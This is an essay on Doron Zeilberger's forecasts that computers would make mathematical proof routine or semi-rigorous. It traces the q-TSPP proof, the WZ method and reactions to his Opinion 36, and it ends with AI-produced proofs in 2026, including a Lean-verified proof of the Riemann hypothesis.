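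Kauers and colleagues had yet to prove that the c defined by this recurrence has the required properties for every n. They knew that checking finitely many cases would be enough, but not how many. They guessed that 400 would do and checked 100. They wrote that they would gladly fill in the details for ten million dollars, and that anyone else could wait twenty years for better computers.

The *Séminaire Lotharingien de Combinatoire* was willing to publish the paper, but not under its full title, which ended "(modulo a finite amount of routine calculations)". The editors and referees objected that the plan might fail and leave the authors with nothing. In *Why Semi-Rigorous Proofs are at least as good as so-called Rigorous Proofs*, Zeilberger (2009) concedes that there was no rigorous proof that the title was correct but denies that it was misleading. The authors withdrew the paper and put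 it in the *Personal Journal of Ekhad and Zeilberger*. Ekhad is Zeilberger's computer.

The editors' objection was reasonable, because the paper lacked two things that the 1993 proposal relies on: a guaranteed outcome and a real price. Completing the calculation for a WZ identity is certain to decide whether the identity is true. Completing the paper's calculation would decide whether a guessed recurrence was right, and if the guess was wrong, the conjecture would still be open. The ten million dollars was not an estimate of any actual cost.

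### From twenty years to a few weeks

The wait was much shorter than twenty years. Koutschan (2009), in *Eliminating Human Insight*, first dealt with the case q = 1, which gives a new proof of Stembridge's theorem. The standard algorithms failed even there. He stopped one after 48 hours, and another had filled about 12 gigabytes of memory after the same time. He instead wrote down the general shape of the telescoping equation, substituted a number for n to find which unknowns were zero, and solved the full symbolic equations only for the rest. Koutschan used numerical substitution, which Zeilberger had proposed as a less computationally demanding substitute for proof, to make the computation for a proof feasible.

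The same approach worked for the full conjecture. Koutschan, Kauers and Zeilberger (2010), in *Proof of George Andrews's and David Robbins's q-TSPP conjecture*, start from a guessed description of c of about 30 megabytes. The certificates that it has the required properties run to 7 gigabytes, which they convert to over a million printed pages, or 2.5 tons of paper. Checking the certificates is routine algebra in principle, though the authors admit that it takes patience and programming skill. The paper appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in February 2011, with George Andrews as the handling editor.

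On the web page for *A Proof Of George Andrews' and David Robbins' q-TSPP Conjecture* (2010), Zeilberger complains that the semi-rigorous version had "failed to impress anyone" and credits Koutschan with cutting a calculation that had seemed likely to take fifty years on a future computer to a couple of weeks on an ordinary one. The semi-rigorous evidence had pointed to the truth, as Zeilberger said it would. But the estimate of the computing time turned out to be badly wrong, because people kept working on the proof. If the journal and everyone else had been satisfied in 2008, there would have been less reason to look for the faster method.

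Andrews had answered *Theorems for a Price* in 1994, in *The Mathematical Intelligencer*. He admired and used the WZ method, but saw no sign in its success that mathematics was about to give up rigour. He wrote that an identity would count as evidence only if Zeilberger's computer had discovered it, it mattered to mathematics beyond the hunt for identities, and it was too complicated for the algorithm to prove.

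q-TSPP clearly mattered. It was the last open conjecture in a well-known list of Richard Stanley's on symmetric plane partitions. It was also too complicated to prove in 2008, although that lasted only until 2010. But the computer did not discover it. Andrews and Robbins did, and the computer found only the recurrence for c. By Andrews's standard, then, the case never counted. I would not put much weight on the requirement that a computer make the discovery, since Zeilberger's argument is about what proofs cost and not about who thinks of the theorem. The short life of the difficulty is the better objection.

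### More rigour instead of less

In *Proofs for a Price*, the philosopher of mathematics Silvia De Toffoli (2024) doubts that mathematicians ever had the certainty that Zeilberger, thirty years earlier, had expected them to give up. Alfred Kempe's proof of the four-colour theorem stood for eleven years before anyone found the gap in it. Vladimir Voevodsky, who won a Fields Medal in 2002, discovered in 2013 that a result he had published more than ten years earlier was false. Mathematicians check and accept arguments that look like proofs to experts, and some of these arguments are wrong.

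In *Opinion 112*, Zeilberger (2010) complains that the *Annals of Mathematics* took years to accept Thomas Hales's computer-assisted proof of the Kepler conjecture, on the densest way to stack spheres, but only months to accept a human proof that turned out to be seriously flawed. He concludes that mathematicians should worry less about rigour, whereas De Toffoli concludes that they should let computers supply more of it. Hales's referees were 99% sure of his proof, and he and his collaborators later verified it formally. When Peter Scholze was unsure of a theorem that a whole theory of his depended on, users of the proof assistant Lean formalised the bulk of the proof in six months, and Scholze came to understand better why it worked.

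De Toffoli points out that formal proofs can also go wrong, because the software may contain a bug or the formal statement may not match the intended theorem. She still expects formal proof to become cheap enough to use. Her version of the Goldbach abstract, dated about 2050, describes a thoroughly checked proof that would cost another $1 million to verify formally.

In *Opinion 189*, dated August 2024, Zeilberger (2024) replies that De Toffoli is unfortunately right about tomorrow, but that his own vision will prevail the day after. This concedes more than it seems to, because the 1993 essay, subtitled "Tomorrow's Semi-Rigorous Mathematical Culture", placed semi-rigorous mathematics tomorrow and non-rigorous mathematics the day after. *Opinion 189* also cites Kurt Gödel for the claim that most short mathematical statements have very long proofs, but Gödel's work shows only that some do.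 That leaves open whether most of the theorems mathematicians care about have very long proofs, and q-TSPP, whose proof shrank from fifty years of computing to a few weeks, does not settle the question.

Recent events favour De Toffoli so far. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 mathematical problems. The next day it withdrew three of them over a sign error, as Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...* (2026). The withdrawals followed the old rule that a proof with a serious error is not a proof. About 45% of the papers, some 325, came with computer-checkable proof code, according to the Xena Project's post *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), which is more rigour than journals normally require. As in De Toffoli's abstract, the other 400 or so have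 an ordinary proof that has yet to be formally checked.

However, the batch is not a fair sample of mathematics. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) that the model received about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each, so OpenAI posted results on fewer than one in ten. Zeilberger's forecast is about problems whose proofs remain too expensive, and those would be among the problems without posted results.

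## Zeilberger's argument that whole areas of proof can be automated

Zeilberger's forecast about certainty is part of a larger one, that computers will take over proof itself. He never set out the whole argument in one place, but *A=B* and his essays supply the steps:

1. Proving a binomial identity used to take ingenuity and now takes none. Petkovšek and colleagues promise their readers "no thought required".
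2. No program can decide every identity, but a program can decide all the identities in a suitable class.
3. Other classes of theorem have fallen in this way, and more will follow.
4. Computers will therefore come to do all the non-trivial proving.

The conclusion is Zeilberger's alone. In *A=B*, he and his two co-authors call their algorithms "modest first steps" and expect that they, "or at least our children", will see proof machines for wider classes of theorem and for quite different ones, but they don't predict the end of human proof. Zeilberger went further in *Theorems for a Price*, where he speculated that certificates would "trivialize" large parts of mathematics. By 1999, he was claiming in an essay called Opinion 36 that everything people can prove today "will soon be provable, faster and better, by computers". The *Notices of the American Mathematical Society* turned the essay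 down. He put it on his website and collected the reactions in *Responses to Opinion 36* (1999).

### Which identities a machine can decide

Petkovšek and colleagues start with the bad news. In 1970 Yuri Matiyasevich completed a proof that no algorithm can tell, for every polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients, whether it has a whole-number solution. One might hope that identities are easier, but Daniel Richardson had already shown in 1968 that in general they are not. Take all the expressions that one can build from

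- the rational numbers, π and ln 2,
- the variable x,
- addition, multiplication and composition (putting one expression inside another),
- the sine, exponential and absolute value functions.

Richardson's theorem is that no algorithm can decide, for every expression E in this class, whether E = 0 for all x.

Many identities in the class are still easy to prove. For example, sin^2(y) + cos^2(y) = 1 holds for every y, so it holds for y = |(ln 2 + πx)^2|. The theorem only rules out a single procedure that gives the right answer for every identity in the class, and a smaller class may well have one. Suppose we allow only sines and cosines of fixed multiples of x, combined by the four basic operations. Let w = e^(ix), where i is the square root of −1. Then sin x = (w − 1/w)/(2i) and cos x = (w + 1/w)/2, and every such identity becomes an identity between quotients of polynomials in w. For instance,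 both sides of sin 2x = 2 sin x cos x become (w^2 − 1/w^2)/(2i).

Arithmetic works the same way. Nobody proves 3 × 3 = 9 from the definition of 3, because decimal notation gives every whole number exactly one name, so comparing the names is enough. Petkovšek and colleagues quote David Bressoud, who remembered a "collective sigh of relief" among mathematicians at the 1970 news. "The all-purpose proof machine may be dead," he wrote, "but tightly targeted machines are thriving," and he thought that algorithms for generating proofs were some of the most important work in his own field.

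### Sixty-four triangles

Petkovšek and colleagues give plane geometry as an example of a subject in which proof has already been automated. The three lines that cut the angles of a triangle in half always meet at a point. They prove this by checking the 64 triangles in which the angles at vertices A and B are each 10°, 20°, … or 80°. They write that the proof is completely rigorous, though most teachers would fail a student for it.

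To see why, put A at (0,0) and B at (1,0), and let a and b be the tangents of half the angles there. The bisectors from A and B are y = ax and y = b(1−x), which cross at

P = (b/(a+b), ab/(a+b)).

The third corner is

C = (b(1−a^2)/D, 2ab/D), where D = (a+b)(1−ab),

and the bisector from C has slope −(1+ab)/(a−b). With a = 1/2 and b = 1/3, for example, P is (2/5, 1/5) and C is (9/25, 12/25). The line joining them has slope −7, which agrees with the formula. In general, P lies on the bisector from C if

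(a−b)·(ab(1−ab) − 2ab) + (1+ab)·(b(1−ab) − b(1−a^2)) = 0.

The left-hand side is a polynomial in a and b. Petkovšek and colleagues allow for powers of each variable up to 7. Suppose such a polynomial is zero whenever a and b both come from a list of eight values. If b is fixed at one of these values, the result is a polynomial in a of degree at most 7 with eight roots, so all its coefficients are zero. Each coefficient is itself a polynomial in b of degree at most 7 that is zero at eight values, so it is zero for every b. Checking 8 × 8 = 64 triangles is therefore enough to prove the equation for all triangles. In the equation above no power exceeds 3, so 4 × 4 = 16 would be enough. The arithmetic has to be exact, since a result that rounds to 0.0000 might not be zero. Choosing fractions for a and b, instead of round angles, keeps it exact.

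Theorems like this have been routine in principle since Descartes introduced coordinates, and computer algebra has made them routine in practice. But somebody has to choose the coordinates. If the variables were the angles, the condition would not be a polynomial, so counting roots would not prove the theorem. Olivier Gérard, who replied to Opinion 36, thought that "finding a suitable representation of the problem", rather than proving or programming, was the centre of mathematical discovery.

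### How far the pattern extends

For binomial identities and the triangle theorem, unlike most theorems, mathematicians can say in advance how far a computer needs to search. Writing a theorem in the form A = B does not provide such a limit. Petkovšek and colleagues list Fermat's Last Theorem among their celebrated identities, as the statement that the number of solutions equals 0, but none of their algorithms applies to it.

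In 1999 Petkovšek said he agreed with Zeilberger's Opinion 36, which he had pinned to his office door, but would have put it "much more cautiously", because the WZ method and its relatives "only cover a tiny portion of the mathematical ground". He wanted a machine that could produce theorems in graph theory, the study of networks, but wondered whether the subject was too close to general logic for such a machine to exist.

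Ira Gessel, who knew the method well and had shown Zeilberger how to discover new identities with it, replied more bluntly. He believed Zeilberger's claim about everything we can prove today was false, and said Zeilberger had given no justification for it. Zeilberger had argued that any theorem a human can prove must be trivial, since humans have little memory and unreliable circuitry. Gessel found this "neither convincing nor (what is worse!) interesting". The argument amounts to a proposal about how to use the word "trivial". Even if Fermat's Last Theorem is trivial in that sense, that doesn't show whether a program could find a proof.

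### The people behind the programs

These proofs now take no ingenuity from the person who runs the program, but people had to devise the algorithm and still did much of the thinking. In his 1991 paper, Zeilberger values general theories, like the one that led him to creative telescoping, above all because they suggest new algorithms. Later, he and Wilf came up with the idea of a WZ pair by studying proofs that the program had printed.

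Zeilberger's answer to this came in 1996, during a dispute with George Andrews about π. The series 4(1 − 1/3 + 1/5 − 1/7 + …) approaches π very slowly. Compare its value after 500,000 terms with π itself:

3.14159065358979324046…

3.14159265358979323846…

The sixth decimal is wrong, the next ten are right, then two are wrong, and after that the digits agree again for a while. Andrews had cited this as a fact that a computer discovered but that took mathematicians of the calibre of Jonathan Borwein, Peter Borwein and Karl Dilcher to prove and explain. Zeilberger (1996), in *Opinion 10*, replied with a single line of Maple, sent to him by Gert Almkvist, that does essentially the same job in less than a second. It asks for the size of the error after n/2 terms, as a series in 1/n. The series begins

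2/n − 2/n^3 + 10/n^5 − 122/n^7 + …

For n = 1,000,000 the first three terms have sizes 2·10^(−6), 2·10^(−18) and 10^(−29). Each one changes only a digit or two, and the long stretches of digits in between are correct.

Zeilberger had also said that the Borweins' and Dilcher's paper won the Chauvenet Prize, an award for mathematical exposition. Dilcher wrote to point out that the prize had gone to a different paper on π, and Zeilberger added an erratum. The mistake doesn't affect the mathematics, but it weakens his contrast between one line of Maple and a prize-winning paper.

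The example does weaken Andrews's contrast between discovering and explaining, because the series is an explanation. But Almkvist knew to ask for an expansion in powers of 1/n, seven years after the Borweins and Dilcher had published theirs. Zeilberger advised mathematicians to stop proving things and program computers to do it. He added that computers would "soon" be better at programming too, and could then teach themselves. If so, the algorithms will need human ingenuity only temporarily. But nothing in the WZ method supports this prediction, because a program that solves linear equations to find a certificate does not get better at writing programs.

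### Proofs and ideas

Dror Bar-Natan had a different complaint about Opinion 36. He counted 29 occurrences of "proof" and its derivatives in the essay and none of "idea". He wrote that mathematics is about ideas and interpretations, and that mathematicians had already left path integrals, a central tool of quantum physics, to the physicists by insisting on theorems and proofs.

Michael Larsen separated the depth of a proof from its length. Mathematicians knew at the time that every odd number above some enormous limit is a sum of three primes. A powerful enough computer could check the smaller cases, and the resulting proof would be much longer than the existing one but no deeper. Larsen thought that a deep proof should explain something and force people to rearrange their thinking. Long computer proofs did not worry him, but it would bother him if an AI announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis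 and added that it was probably too difficult for a human to grasp.

*A=B* contains a rather surprising example for Bar-Natan's side. Calculating the length of an arc of an ellipse leads to integrals such as

F(z) = the integral of 1/√((1−x^2)(1−k^2·x^2)) from x = 0 to x = z.

Adrien-Marie Legendre struggled with these integrals for a long time. Then Carl Jacobi inverted F, making z a function of the integral. The same step for a circle leads from the arcsine to the sine, which is much easier to handle. Jacobi's inverse functions, the elliptic functions, led to the theory of modular forms, which Wiles needed to prove Fermat's Last Theorem.

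Petkovšek and colleagues think it lucky that Jacobi had no computer. His contemporaries could have tabulated F numerically and would have lost most of their reason to invert it. With computer algebra, they could also have proved the main formula for adding two values of F by differentiating both sides and simplifying. The theory might then have gone undiscovered, though nobody can know. Zeilberger was one of the people who raised this possibility, which is awkward for anyone who measures progress by how many proofs have become routine.

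### Forecasts with dates

*Theorems for a Price* lists ten identities in increasing order of sophistication. The first is 2 + 2 = 4, which Zeilberger says was very deep when cave-dwellers first discovered it. Several binomial sums follow, and the last entry is the Riemann hypothesis. This concerns the function ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + …, extended to complex numbers s, and states that every non-real s with ζ(s) = 0 has real part 1/2. How evenly the prime numbers are spread depends on whether it is true. In 1993 Zeilberger thought people would quite likely consider the hypothesis trivial in two hundred years.

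In *Opinion 97*, Zeilberger (2009) predicted that within fifty years Wiles's proof would become "utterly trivial", something a small computer could do in a few nanoseconds. He expected humans to keep writing the programs during those fifty years. *Opinions of Doron Zeilberger* (2025) lists a March 2016 piece by him titled "Tic-Tac-Toe, Checkers, Chess, Go, and next is MATHEMATICS!"

The part about programming failed first. In 2025 mathematicians were using AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system in which a language model writes programs and improves them over many rounds. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived*, from April 2026, describes this and several other cases, most of them involving general language models. Ernest Ryu used ChatGPT to settle a 42-year-old open question about an optimisation method. ChatGPT kept producing wrong proofs with useful steps, and Ryu checked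 each attempt and fed the correct parts back. None of the mathematicians interviewed expected AI to replace them.

### The Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. The proof was about 17 million lines of Lean. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, already contained an expert-vetted statement of the hypothesis. Two separate tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem was exactly this statement, and several independent checkers accepted the proof.

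Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports further checks, including one by an independently written program that covered all 1,484,729 declarations the theorems depend on. On 25 November, Luke Sernau, with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, posted a version of about 76,000 lines, which also passed.

The proof came 33 years after Zeilberger's list. He had allowed two hundred years for the hypothesis to seem trivial, and so far it doesn't, but he plainly expected slower progress. He was also wrong about the route, at least as he described it in the 1990s, because Claude is a general-purpose language model and not a targeted algorithm for a class of theorems. Alpöge chose the line of attack, adapting a known argument for a simpler analogue of the problem. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes Alpöge as saying that "Claude far outpaced me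 near the finish line".

Richardson's theorem and related results don't rule out such a system, because they only exclude a procedure that never fails. A language model can fail on any problem, and its failure doesn't show whether the statement is true, whereas Petkovšek's algorithm finds no closed form only when none exists. The choice between an impossible universal machine and many targeted ones had left out a general system that works often enough to be useful.

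The objection about certificates also needs adjusting, because a Lean proof is itself a certificate, hard to find and routine to check. Any theorem with a formal proof has one, but there is no advance limit on the search for it. As certificates, the 17 million lines look quite like the "routine, albeit possibly very long" ones that Zeilberger imagined in 1993, although by 2022 he was calling the use of Lean in research a step in the wrong direction.

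Andrej Bauer's 1999 reply to Opinion 36 came closer to predicting how automated proof would develop. He thought computers would first need a large store of mathematics in a language they could manipulate, and he expected computer scientists to need two or three decades to develop the tools. Alpöge's proof is built on Mathlib, which is such a store. Bauer also predicted that by 2029 computers would be as good at mathematics as they were at chess in 1999, two years after one had beaten the world champion. In *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, the mathematician Kit Yates (2026) already judges that AI has overtaken humans.

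Larsen's worry has also partly come true. McBurnett also quotes Kevin Buzzard, a leading advocate of Lean, as saying, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true." Rubinstein's attempt at a readable account, written with the help of three AI systems, had reached 265 pages by 22 November and still rested on thirteen hypotheses that it did not prove outright.

De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, argue that a proof must be something people can share, understand and gain insight from. By their definition, Alpöge's file is not yet a proof. But the Riemann hypothesis is true regardless, and number theorists can now rely on it. Their objection is stronger as a description of the work that remains. In a lecture that summer, Terence Tao had already called on mathematicians to give less credit for being first to a proof and more for digesting it. The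 cut from 17 million lines to 76,000 in five days suggests that AI will do some of the digesting too.

### Opinion 196

In *Opinion 196*, written five months before the Riemann proof, Zeilberger (2026) predicts that humans will soon do mathematics only for fun, apart from perhaps fifty "math grandmasters" who compete in tournaments. Computers, which he calls our "silicon masters", will do everything non-trivial. He hopes that they will also give up the human obsession with certainty and refuse to waste their time on statements that interest humans. Claude has so far done neither. It proved the Riemann hypothesis, the statement that number theorists cared about most, and it did so in Lean, which checks every step of a proof.

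The essay also changes what the forecast means. Zeilberger now holds that a theorem is trivial if a human can prove it, and still trivial, "but a bit less so", if only a computer can. He reserves "deep" for statements that even computers can establish only with high probability. By this standard the Riemann hypothesis became trivial on 20 November, as any other conjecture will once somebody proves it. That leaves no non-trivial proofs for computers to take over, so events cannot test the forecast in this form. They could test the 1999 claim that computers would soon prove everything we can and do it better.
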